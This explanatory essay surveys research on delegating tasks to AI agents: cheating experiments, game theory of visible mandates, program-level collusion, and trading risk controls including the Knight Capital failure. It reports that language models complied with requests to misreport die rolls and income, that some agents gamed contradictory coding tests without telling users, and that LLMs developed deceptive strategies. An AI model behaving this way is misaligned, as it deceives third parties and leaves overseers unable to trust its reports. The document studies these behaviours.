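Study 2 had 801 participants, and those in the three delegation groups could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. The researchers expected more people to delegate when the instructions were vaguer, but about half did so in every group. The Study 2 figures for programs cover only the people who chose to delegate, who might have been unusually keen to cheat. Such keenness probably doesn't explain the pattern, since the results were almost the same when delegation was compulsory.

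The scoring makes the dial look somewhat worse than it is. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who clicked at random would have had a 14% chance of choosing it, about the rate of honesty the study found. But people weren't clicking at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half cheated as much as possible, well above the one in seven expected by chance. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

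### Deniability and moral distance

Köbis and colleagues start from the idea that cheating is morally uncomfortable because people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest or being seen that way. Someone who writes "when the die shows 1, report 6" feels that discomfort in full, whereas someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit" has not mentioned lying, even though lying is the only way to raise the profit in this task.

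The vague instructions gave people an excuse but didn't really hide the outcome. The researchers showed the three sets of training data to a separate group and asked what a machine trained on each would do, and the most common answers were right.

Honesty fell from 95% to 75% with explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. Deniability can't explain the drop, because those participants had to state every false report. Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead authors, speaks of a "convenient moral distance" between people and their actions, which could matter even when the instruction is clear. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) reported a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers could rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

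The drop might also come entirely from deciding in advance, rather than from using a machine. People who reported for themselves reacted to one roll at a time, while people who wrote rules had to decide beforehand what to report for each of the six numbers. No group decided in advance and then reported without a program, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The vaguer instructions also differed in other ways. Two of the three training datasets gave participants a ready-made way to cheat, and the dashboard experiment with repricing rules showed how much a one-click option can change what people choose. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about guilt and responsibility, but could not clearly interpret the answers. The ranking of the four methods is therefore much better established than the reason for it.

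### Requests in ordinary language

A prompt can be as vague as a dial setting or as exact as a rule. In Study 3, 390 people wrote one instruction for a chatbot and one for a human agent, and also reported die rolls themselves. They then told the researchers which numbers they had wanted each agent to report.

By this measure, about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, the same share as with explicit rules. People didn't ask machines for significantly more cheating than they asked of humans. The 25% may be too low, because some people may not have admitted what they wanted. Independent readers saw dishonesty in 40% of the instructions, which is still far below the 85% with the dial.

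Perhaps people cheated less because an empty text box doesn't offer "maximize profit" as a ready-made choice. If so, a software vendor that fills the box with a template about maximizing profit might bring back some of the cheating seen with the dial. Köbis and colleagues did not test this.

The larger difference was in what the agents did. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and offered them up to 50 cents for matching what the principal wanted, so refusing cost them money. The human agents complied with only 42% of the requests for full cheating, while GPT-4 complied with 93%. Machines still complied, and many humans still refused, when each received instructions meant for the other.

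Of the 390 principals, 55 asked the machine to cheat fully. Agents complying at the human rate would have carried out about 23 of these requests, and agents complying at GPT-4's rate about 51. A firm that replaces its sales staff with automated agents could therefore get more dishonest reports without anyone in management becoming less honest.

### Declaring income for a tax

Study 4 replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. The analysis covered 695 principals, who again wrote instructions for a human and a machine.

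This time, principals did ask the machine agent for slightly more cheating. On average, they wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for the human agent. When principals asked for full evasion, meaning no declared income, human agents complied in 26% of responses and machine agents in 61%.

When asked for full evasion, human and machine agents each declared the whole income in 35% of cases, so the humans were no more likely to refuse outright. But 39% of human responses declared part of the income, compared with 4% of machine responses. A company that replaces people with machine agents may therefore lose employees who quietly moderate a bad instruction, as well as those who would object to it.

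### Reminders and prohibitions

Köbis and colleagues first used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. In December 2024 and January 2025, they gave the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task to an earlier version of GPT-4 and three newer models. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of the requests, while the earlier GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%.

They then added one of three sentences. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity, the second a statement that inaccurate reporting of the die roll is a form of dishonesty, and the third a prohibition: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each sentence either in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that the user doesn't see, or at the end of the user's message.

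All six combinations led GPT-4 to report honestly in most cases. The three newer models mostly cheated under five of them and became mostly honest only when the prohibition came at the end of the user's message. In the tax task, where the models cheated less often to begin with, putting any of the three sentences at the end of the user's message worked for every model except Llama.

A person who wants to cheat won't add a prohibition to their own request, so a firm would need software that adds it automatically. The firm would also have to foresee each kind of misconduct, because a rule like "Never misreport sales to a supplier" probably wouldn't stop an agent from writing fake reviews. A ban can also have side effects. When GPT-5-mini was told not to collude, it set prices almost at cost.

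All four models are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. Recent studies mostly test instead whether agents cheat on their own initiative. *CheatBench* (2026) reports that telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. On matched tasks, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

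Newer models don't all behave this way. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents coding tasks that they could not complete honestly because a test contradicted the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. Three other models cheated 264 times and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of those cases. But a model that doesn't cheat unprompted might still cheat when its owner asks it to, so a firm can't infer from these results whether its own agent would comply with a dishonest request. It could test this by giving the agent a few dozen such requests.

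### When programming an agent makes people fairer

Older research suggests the opposite. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a prize and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The study also used a variant in which the proposer keeps their share even after a rejection.

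People who programmed an agent to make the offer gave away an average of 7.22 of the 20 lottery tickets, compared with 6.39 for people who made the offer directly. In a second experiment, participants received an offer of only two or three tickets. Those who dealt with the other player directly accepted it 62% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had programmed an agent in advance.

A third experiment showed that this effect doesn't require software. Some participants stated beforehand, without an agent, which offers they would accept. They accepted 46% of the unfair offers, compared with 45% for people who programmed an agent and 60% for people who decided on the spot. De Melo and colleagues suggest that people who must decide about every possible offer look for a consistent principle and find one in fairness.

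*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) found that people programmed self-driving cars to cooperate more than they did when driving themselves, because the immediate selfish reward was less prominent to them. Gratch told the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, in *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making*, that the team had expected the opposite. Cosmos reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that the effect persisted when people could reprogram their vehicles during the interaction. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that groups facing a shared risk also cooperated more when their members delegated to agents, though the benefit was smaller when humans and agents played together.

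These results conflict only partly with the die-roll study. Participants in the 2018 ticket-splitting experiments specified their agents' decisions completely, so their results should be compared with those for explicit rules, not the dial. The findings still differ, because explicit rules made people less honest about die rolls but fairer to another player. The presence of that player may matter. An even split is an easy principle to think of when dividing a prize, but people reporting die rolls to a researcher may decide that a few cents hurt nobody.

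### Bargaining with a difficult counterpart

The fairness results are harder to apply to a negotiation over price. In their fourth experiment, de Melo and colleagues had 96 people sell a consignment of mobile phones to a buyer who made only poor offers. Half bargained themselves, and half taught an agent to bargain for them by responding to 21 example offers. The agents reached a deal in 23% of their negotiations, compared with 44% for people who bargained themselves. The agents' final demands averaged 484 points out of a possible 760, compared with 307 for people.

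de Melo and colleagues read this as a stronger concern for fairness. A greedy seller would also have demanded more, and a negotiation that ended without a deal earned nothing. They themselves cite earlier work by Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon in which people's programs came closer to self-interested game theory than their direct decisions did.

Experience can also change what people are willing to authorise. Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2018), in *Welcome to the Real World*, asked people which of 17 tactics they would allow a negotiating agent to use, then had them bargain with a program for ten minutes and asked again. The analysis covered 225 people. Those who had faced a tough program became more willing to authorise deception, although the program had never lied to them. Whether the program was polite or rude made no significant difference. The participants only rated tactics for an imaginary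 agent, but a purchasing manager who has spent years dealing with hard bargainers might well write a harsher mandate than a newcomer.

### From a few cents to a firm

Participants in the die-roll task could earn at most 25 cents by cheating. Nobody audited their reports, and no manager or customer would see them. A firm can gain far more from a false report, and lose far more if someone discovers it. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which could deter some people. They also cite studies in which behaviour in the task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices. These studies support using the task as a measure of personal honesty, but they don't show that the dial's effect would be as large at work.

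Firms also add layers. A director might set a profit target, a manager might turn it into a prompt, and the agent might choose the method. Each of them could then say that they never asked for anything improper. None of these experiments included such a chain. (A later section covers the legal weight of a vague instruction.)

The dial result carries over least well to real businesses because participants could raise profit only by lying. A shop owner who asks for more profit may be thinking of better stock or a cheaper supplier, so the 85% figure is not an estimate of how many managers would cheat. But an innocent request can still lead to conduct that the owner would have refused to write as an instruction. For example, agents given a prompt about long-run profit settled on high prices.

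A firm could keep the goal but require an explicit rule wherever cheating would be profitable. For the kettle rebate, the mandate would have to state what the agent should report when sales fall short of 500. The die-roll results suggest that fewer people would ask for a false report if they had to state it explicitly, though some still might.

Köbis and colleagues also suggest making it easy not to delegate. In both language studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do such a task themselves next time. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a bargaining experiment, also found that more participants preferred an AI that advised them (44%) than one that acted for them (19%), even though the AI that acted for them produced the largest gains. A firm that buys agents to save labour is less likely to let its staff choose not to delegate.

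Better wording can't help when the principal gives no instruction. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent by looking at its past die-roll reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A firm that compares pricing tools only by the profits of earlier customers chooses in much the same way, and an auditor would find nothing improper in its mandate.

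## What competitors and trading partners can see of the rule

A mandate can change what people outside the firm do long before an auditor reads it. In the repricing example, the slower shop charged $6 only because it knew the faster one would match its price. Competitors adjust to rules they can see, so an owner may write a rule partly to influence them.

Economists often study this with models of firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose firms A and B sell the same product, and each unit costs c to make. The market price is a minus total output, where a is $60 more than c, so the profit on each unit is $60 minus total output. If the owners set output themselves, and each picks the most profitable amount given the other's choice, each firm makes 20 units and earns $400.

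Now A's owner lets an agent choose output and publicly rewards the agent for sales. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, use a standard version in which the agent maximises profit plus a bonus of α per unit. If B produces q units, A's agent produces (60 + α − q)/2, which is α/2 more than the owner would have produced. B expects this and produces less. A ends up producing (60 + 2α)/3 units and B (60 − α)/3, and each unit earns a profit of (60 − α)/3. A's total profit is highest when α is $15.

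| Published bonus per unit | Output (A, B) | Profit per unit | Total profit (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 20 | $20 | $400, $400 |
| A pays $15 | 30, 15 | $15 | $450, $225 |
| Both pay $12 | 24, 24 | $12 | $288, $288 |
| Only B pays $12 | 16, 28 | $16 | $256, $448 |

A gains only because B cuts its output. If B kept making 20 units, A's agent would make 27.5 and A would earn $343.75, less than with no bonus.

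B's owner can publish a bonus too. If both owners choose at the same time, each sets a bonus of $12, and both earn less than if neither had paid one. Neither can avoid this loss by dropping the bonus alone, as the last row shows. Customers benefit because the price is $8 lower than without bonuses.

The order of moves also matters. If A's agent has to commit to its output first, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's formulas imply that only B's owner pays a bonus. A then earns $200 and B earns $300, whereas without agents A would have earned $450 by moving first and B would have earned $225.

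Visible instructions can also raise prices. In the two-shop market, where firms choose prices, each shop's best response to a higher price from the other is to raise its own. If both owners publicly tell their agents to treat each unit as costing 55 cents more than it does, prices rise from $4 to about $4.36, and each shop earns about $333 a week instead of $320.

### Secret instructions

The duopoly result requires B to see the bonus and believe it is real. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) notes that this assumption has drawn harsh criticism.

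Suppose A merely claims to pay its agent a $15 bonus, and B believes it and makes 15 units. A then earns the most, $506.25, by secretly cancelling the bonus and making 22.5 units. B can work this out, so it has no reason to believe the claim. The only outputs that neither firm wants to change are 20 units each, the same as without agents.

Katz (1991) makes the general argument in *Game-Playing Agents* that secret contracts leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes of the original game unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. The argument requires that everyone know some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Under these conditions, secrecy raises each owner's profit in the duopoly from $288 to $400 at the customers' expense.

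Katz adds that these conditions typically fail. A firm may pay commission simply to get its sales staff to work, and the commission also makes them compete harder. A competitor who has never seen their contracts can guess that they include a commission. Competitors can't make the same guess about software, which doesn't need a commission to work hard. But they may know that a firm rents a popular repricer that can't go below a certain price, or uses a language model that tends to avoid price wars. A limitation that everybody knows about could commit a firm much as a published rule would, provided the firm can't easily switch tools.

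Many countries require listed companies to announce what they pay their managers. According to Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, Katz questions the effect of these announcements because they disclose the payments but not the rule that produced them. Similarly, a competitor who watches a repricer's prices sees the results of its pricing rule but not the rule itself.

### Hiring an agent as a signal

*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which delegation helps even though nobody else observes it. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the agent an incentive or an instruction, whether the game can repeat, and the probability that others observe the delegation.

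In other cases the counterparty sees that a firm has hired an agent, but not the terms of the contract. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, use a bargaining game that could describe a supplier and a shop with $6 to divide. The supplier offers the shop either $1 or $5, and both get nothing if the shop refuses. A shop that decides for itself will accept $1, so the supplier offers $1. The shop could instead hire an agent and pay them only for refusing $1 or accepting $5. If the supplier sees this contract, it offers $5.

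If the supplier sees only that the shop has hired an agent, it has to guess whether the agent is tough. It will offer $5 if it thinks the chance of that is at least four in five, because this offer earns it $1 for certain, while a low offer has at most a one-in-five chance of earning it $5. In another equilibrium, the shop hires nobody because the supplier would assume any agent was weak. Koçkesen and Ok find this equilibrium unreasonable. The shop is unlikely to pay an agent to accept an offer it would have accepted itself, so hiring one suggests a tough contract.

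A supplier can infer that a firm's agent is a tough bargainer if the agent is costly and the firm has no other reason to use it. But firms also use software agents to save labour, so a supplier who meets one can't conclude much about how tough it is.

The shop also has to stick to the contract. Once the supplier has offered $1, the shop and its agent would both gain by agreeing to accept it. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, explain that the threat fails if they can freely renegotiate and the contract can cover every outcome. But it can survive if the shop never sees the supplier's offer. An agent who asks for easier terms might then be facing a low offer or trying to keep part of a high one, so the shop can reasonably refuse. Gerratana and Koçkesen also give a similar-looking game in which the threat still fails. A shop owner who sees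 every offer on her phone and can rewrite the prompt at any time will find it hard to convince a supplier that her agent would walk away.

### Rules that others can almost see

A competitor might get only a fairly reliable report of the rule, or might have to spend time reading it. Either problem weakens commitment more than one might expect.

Suppose A commits to 30 units, and B receives a report on A's output that is right 99% of the time. If B is sure that A has chosen 30, it makes 15 units whatever the report says, because it treats any other report as an error. A can then earn more by secretly making 22.5. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, finds that even slight noise of this kind eliminates the advantage of moving first.

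Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out random choices. If players can randomise and the noise is small, his game also has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) reports an experiment on this question with economics students. In each condition, 20 first movers chose between a committing move and the ordinary one, and 20 second movers saw a report of the choice. They played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. When 1% of reports were wrong, the number of first movers who chose to commit rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. When 10% were wrong, it rose from 7 to 14. The students evidently learned to rely on an imperfect report, which is a problem for Bagwell's prediction, at least in a game with only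 two choices on each side.

*The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows a similar effect in theory. If the second mover has to pay even a little to observe the first, payoffs in many standard games are the same as if it couldn't observe at all. If B already expects A to make 30 units, B has no reason to pay to check, and if B doesn't check, A has no reason to make 30. A firm that publishes its pricing policy in a long document may therefore commit itself to very little if no competitor bothers to open it.

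### Programs that read each other

Competitors who can read a rule can adjust to it, and can also make their own rule depend on it. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, connect visible delegation with cooperation. Gerratana and Koçkesen list their paper among those that prove "folk theorems" for games with visible delegation, which show that a wide range of outcomes, including cooperative ones, can be equilibria.

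*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows that two players who meet only once can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if their decision rules are visible to each other. In this game, both players do better if both cooperate, but each gains by defecting. Each player submits a program that can read the other's text before it acts. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate, and neither gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would respond by defecting.

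In the duopoly, both firms could submit a program that sets output at 15 units if the other program is identical and 20 if it isn't. Each earns $450. A firm that submits a different program faces 20 units from its competitor and can earn at most $400. A harsher punishment could sustain unequal splits. For example, a shared program could assign 20 units to A and 10 to B, earning them $600 and $300, and set either firm's output at 60 units if the other deviates, which leaves neither with a profit. Tennenholtz proves more generally that program equilibria can give the players any feasible payoffs, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

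In Tennenholtz's own example, two programmers decide whether to share resources such as disk space, and their cooperation is harmless. Cooperation between sellers, however, forms a cartel. If each firm cuts its output from 20 units to 15, the firms' combined profit rises by $100 and their customers lose $350. The firms can coordinate this through their published programs, without having to meet or exchange promises.

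Requiring identical text makes the agreement fragile, since a difference of one space would start a price war. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that each search for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and defect if they can't find one within a set length. Two such programs cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's.

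Duclaux and colleagues also let programs have only partial information about each other, such as knowing that the opponent belongs to a certain group. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged as successful programs spread. They treat this cooperation as collusion and suggest controlling what agents can learn about one another. For pricing rules, this is a reason to be careful with general publication. (Disclosure to a regulator alone doesn't raise the same problem.)

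Reading programs is harder in practice than in these models. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models may change this, because they can read and write such programs and can also read strategies written in ordinary prose. But in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models that played by submitting programs developed deceptive strategies as well as cooperative ones.

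### Orders that others can predict

For a trader, being readable usually just means that others know when the next order is coming. Suppose a firm is selling 100,000 shares, 10,000 of them at eleven each day. The price is $21, and every 10,000 shares sold quickly push it down by 20 cents. If no one else traded on the firm's schedule, it would get an average of $20.90 a share for that day's order.

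A trader who has worked out the firm's schedule borrows 10,000 shares and sells them just before eleven for an average of $20.90, the price the firm would otherwise have received. The firm's sale then takes the price from $20.80 to $20.60, so the firm gets an average of only $20.70. The trader buys back 10,000 shares at an average of $20.70, which lifts the price to $20.80 again. The trader has made $2,000, and the firm has received $2,000 less.

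The firm could also gain by announcing the sale to everyone, which traders call sunshine trading. A buyer who sees 10,000 shares come up for sale without warning may suspect that the seller knows something bad, and bid less. If the firm published its schedule weeks ago, today's sale can't be a reaction to today's news, and interested buyers can have their money ready. If this halves the fall in price, the firm gets $20.95 a share, which is $500 a day more than if nobody had known.

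Which effect is larger depends on who knows about the sale. If many traders expect the price to recover after eleven, they will compete to buy when someone sells early, which makes selling early less profitable. The firm is probably worst off when a few traders have worked out its schedule and potential buyers haven't.

Funds that track a share index can't keep their plans secret. When the index's publisher announces that a company will join, anyone can estimate what the funds must buy and roughly when. Some traders may buy first to sell to the funds at a higher price, while existing shareholders may get ready to sell. A fund could check whether this raised its costs by comparing the price it paid with prices before the announcement and some weeks afterwards. A rise that later disappears would suggest that the fund paid more because its purchase was predictable.

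A firm can also publish a rule without making its next order predictable. If the rule is to sell 10,000 shares each day at a randomly chosen time, traders who want to sell before the firm does won't know when to act.

### When publication invites gaming

People who know how an algorithm scores them may change whatever it measures. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models a firm that uses an algorithm with two features to decide whom to hire. One feature makes people more productive and takes effort to improve, though less for talented applicants. The other is only correlated with talent, and anyone who knows about it can fake it with almost no effort.

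Suppose an automated purchasing agent ranks suppliers by how reliably they deliver and how fast they answer emails, because good suppliers have tended to answer quickly. If the firm publishes the formula, every supplier can set up an automatic reply, and response speed will no longer help identify the good ones.

Publishing the formula can still benefit the firm. While it is secret, good suppliers can rely on their fast replies to set them apart. Once it is public and every supplier replies quickly, good suppliers have to compete on deliveries. If they can improve deliveries much more cheaply than weak suppliers can, only they will do so, and the firm can tell the two groups apart. If their advantage is small, both groups improve and the firm can't distinguish them, but it may still benefit if reliable delivery is valuable enough.

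Wang and colleagues find that publishing the rule can even be better for the firm when the easily faked feature predicts well, because that is when good applicants have the least reason to improve the useful feature. In most cases where the firm prefers to publish, the applicants would prefer secrecy, since they bear the burden of improving.

The result depends on the rule having a feature that is worth improving. A share-selling schedule has no such feature, because traders who learn about the schedule don't become better buyers by selling first.

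### Proving that an agent kept to its rule

A firm may want a customer to trust its rule but not want everyone to see it. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's pricing agent and a buyer's purchasing agent, each with its own mandate and its own estimate of the product's value.

A pricing agent and a buying agent can fail to trade even if their principals want the same split of the value. Suppose the seller's rule leaves the buyer 20% of the product's value, and the buyer's rule requires 20%. If the pricing agent estimates that the product is worth $30, it sets the price at $24. If the buying agent estimates that it is worth $28, it will pay at most $22.40. Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule won't help, because the two agents' estimates of the value differ.

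Xie therefore separates signal evidence from execution evidence. Signal evidence shows what the seller's agent estimated, which can justify a high price. Execution evidence shows that the agent followed its rule, which can reassure a buyer who fears that the agent charges whatever it can get.

The seller could first publish a hash of its pricing program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. For each sale, cryptography or special hardware would then show that this program produced the price from the declared inputs, without revealing the program itself. A protocol could also check whether an offer exceeded the buyer's maximum without revealing that maximum to the seller.

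A proof covers only part of the chain from the principal's instructions to the price. A full guarantee needs evidence of what the principal authorised, what data the agent used and whether it ran the right program. Xie's benchmark multiplies the coverage of these three stages, so 90% coverage at each gives 73% overall.

Proof of the rule may let both sides write looser mandates. In Xie's numerical example, a product is worth either 1 or 3. Without proof, the seller lets its agent charge more when its estimate is high, and the buyer responds by demanding a 25% share of the value. With proof, the seller adopts a restrained rule and the buyer accepts a 5% share. The buyer gains, and the seller's payoff rises from 0.854 to 1.099, so the seller would pay up to 0.245 for the proof.

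The example shows that this can happen but gives little indication of how often. It subtracts 0.223 from the buyer's payoff for using the strict mandate, to account for setup and for good offers wrongly refused. The buyer gains 0.2278 from strictness against the flexible seller and 0.2199 against the restrained one. If the deduction were outside this narrow range, the buyer would use the same mandate with or without proof. The example also assumes that proof raises the credible share of the seller's restraint from 20% to 100%. Xie's paper is theoretical and reports no experiment.

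A valid execution proof doesn't guarantee that the inputs were honest. Suppose a seller's rule leaves the buyer 20% of the product's estimated value to them. The seller could feed the program data that inflate that estimate from $30 to $40. The program would then correctly return a price of $32 instead of $24, and the proof would be valid. Someone also has to check that the seller used the version of the program it committed to. No proof can show what the product is worth to the buyer, or that 20% is a fair share.

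Outside the proof, the model assumes that neither principal can easily override its agent after seeing what the agent has learned. The seller also shows restraint partly because buyers remember who overcharged them. A seller that can open a new account under another name can largely avoid being recognized.

A seller may provide too little evidence that it executed its rule, because it ignores the time buyers save when they no longer have to check its prices. It may also provide too much proof that its estimate was high, if that proof only persuades buyers to pay more.

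A seller could also show such a proof to a competitor. Tennenholtz's sellers had to let each other read their programs and trust that the programs they read were the ones running. A proof that a secret program will restrict output as long as the competitor's program does could remove both obstacles to the cartel.

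## Limits, tests and records when the rule cannot be read

A seller can prove to customers that its agent ran a certain program, but the proof doesn't show whether that program will later do something ruinous. A firm that can't read its agent's rule can still control which orders reach the market by having separate software check each one against hard limits.

### One order and six checks

Suppose a firm gives an agent a budget of $1 million to buy shares. The agent has spent $970,000 and has orders for another $25,000 waiting in the market. It now proposes to buy 500 shares at $20 each, for a total of $10,000.

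| Check | Limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and permission | Approved agents, accounts and shares | All approved | Pass |
| Price band | Within 5% of the last price ($20.20) | $20.00 | Pass |
| Order size | $10,000 | $10,000 | Pass |
| Total exposure | $1,000,000 | $1,005,000 | Reject |
| Rate of orders | 20 a minute | Fourth this minute | Pass |
| Stop switch | No orders while it is on | Off | Pass |

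The order fails one check, so it never reaches the exchange. If the software had counted only completed purchases, the total would have been $980,000 and the order would have gone through.

The check on total exposure matters most because a limit on each trade doesn't limit the sum. An agent with a $1 million budget can send 500 orders of $10,000, each within the size limit, and commit $5 million. The rate limit of 20 orders a minute only slows this down. The agent still commits its whole budget in five minutes and the full $5 million in 25.

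The other checks have gaps too. A price band tied to the last price moves with the market, including any rise caused by the agent's own buying. Ten consecutive 5% rises compound to 63%, so the firm also needs a fixed maximum price. If it runs two agents with a budget of $1 million each, it needs a limit on their combined spending unless it is willing to spend $2 million. A stop switch can cancel waiting orders and block new ones, but it can't reverse a completed trade.

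Even a limit on total exposure doesn't always limit the loss. An agent that buys $1 million of shares with cash can lose at most $1 million. An agent that borrows 50,000 shares and sells them at $20 also has $1 million of exposure. But if the price rises to $60 before it buys them back, the firm loses $2 million.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In roughly 45 minutes, one of its systems built up positions on which the firm lost more than $460 million. This account comes from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings.

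The system was a router, which took customers' orders ("parent" orders) and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent orders. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight had written new router code to take part.

Knight meant the new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had counted the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the router, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete and would keep trading. Knight didn't test whether the function still worked after the move.

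To switch on the new programme, Knight's programmers reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. On any server that still had the old code, setting the flag to "yes" would switch on Power Peg instead.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

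Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the parent orders as complete but didn't send that record to the router.

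Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still held Power Peg, so they began to malfunction in the same way.

From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and short positions of about $3.15 billion. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those minutes, and prices moved by more than 10%.

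The average trade was about 100 shares, so an ordinary limit on order size would have stopped almost none of them. Knight had a price band, set at 9.5% from the best quoted price, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. A limit on net exposure would have missed most of the problem, since purchases minus sales came to only about $350 million.

Knight also had a suitable limit on paper. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million gross limit, which counted purchases and sales together. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed that limit in under a second. But nothing connected the limit to the router. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen that gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

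The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. The comparison would have shown millions of orders leaving after 212 had entered, which is a clear sign of a fault whatever the normal rate of orders. This check might have worked better than a cap on that rate, which would have to be loose on a router that handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares.

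Knight had a warning the year before, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added a line to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

Knight's router code was opaque to the people running it, because they couldn't predict what it would do and, for much of those 45 minutes, didn't know which version was trading. This was true even though anyone at Knight with access to the router could have read the code line by line. Reading the new code more carefully wouldn't have helped, since it was fine. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

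### What US and EU rules require

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. That rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give others access to one. The EU's closest equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, which covers investment firms that trade by algorithm.

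| | Market Access Rule | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Reject orders that would exceed total credit or capital thresholds, break price or size limits, or look like duplicates | Price bands, maximum order value and volume, message limits, risk limits, and an automatic cut-off after a set number of repeated executions |
| Testing | Yearly review of the controls; the chief executive certifies that they comply | Tests away from live systems before launch; yearly stress tests at twice the busiest level of the past six months |
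| Software changes | No specific provision | Review before any material change; a log of what changed, when, who did it and who approved it |
| Stopping | No specific provision | Power to cancel any or all waiting orders at once; alerts within five seconds |
| Records | A written description of the controls, plus procedures and reviews | Complete trade and account records, which the firm compares with those of exchanges and brokers |

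The US rule mostly covers the controls around the algorithm. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so a customer can't loosen them, and it must describe its controls in writing, but not the trading strategy. Although the rule has no specific requirements for installing software, the SEC relied on the rule's general duty to manage risk when it acted against Knight over its handling of the new code.

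RTS 6 goes further and requires a firm to test that its algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner" and keeps working in stressed markets. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithm operates, and the firm remains fully responsible for software it buys. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind every order, which helps it use a stop switch on the right program.

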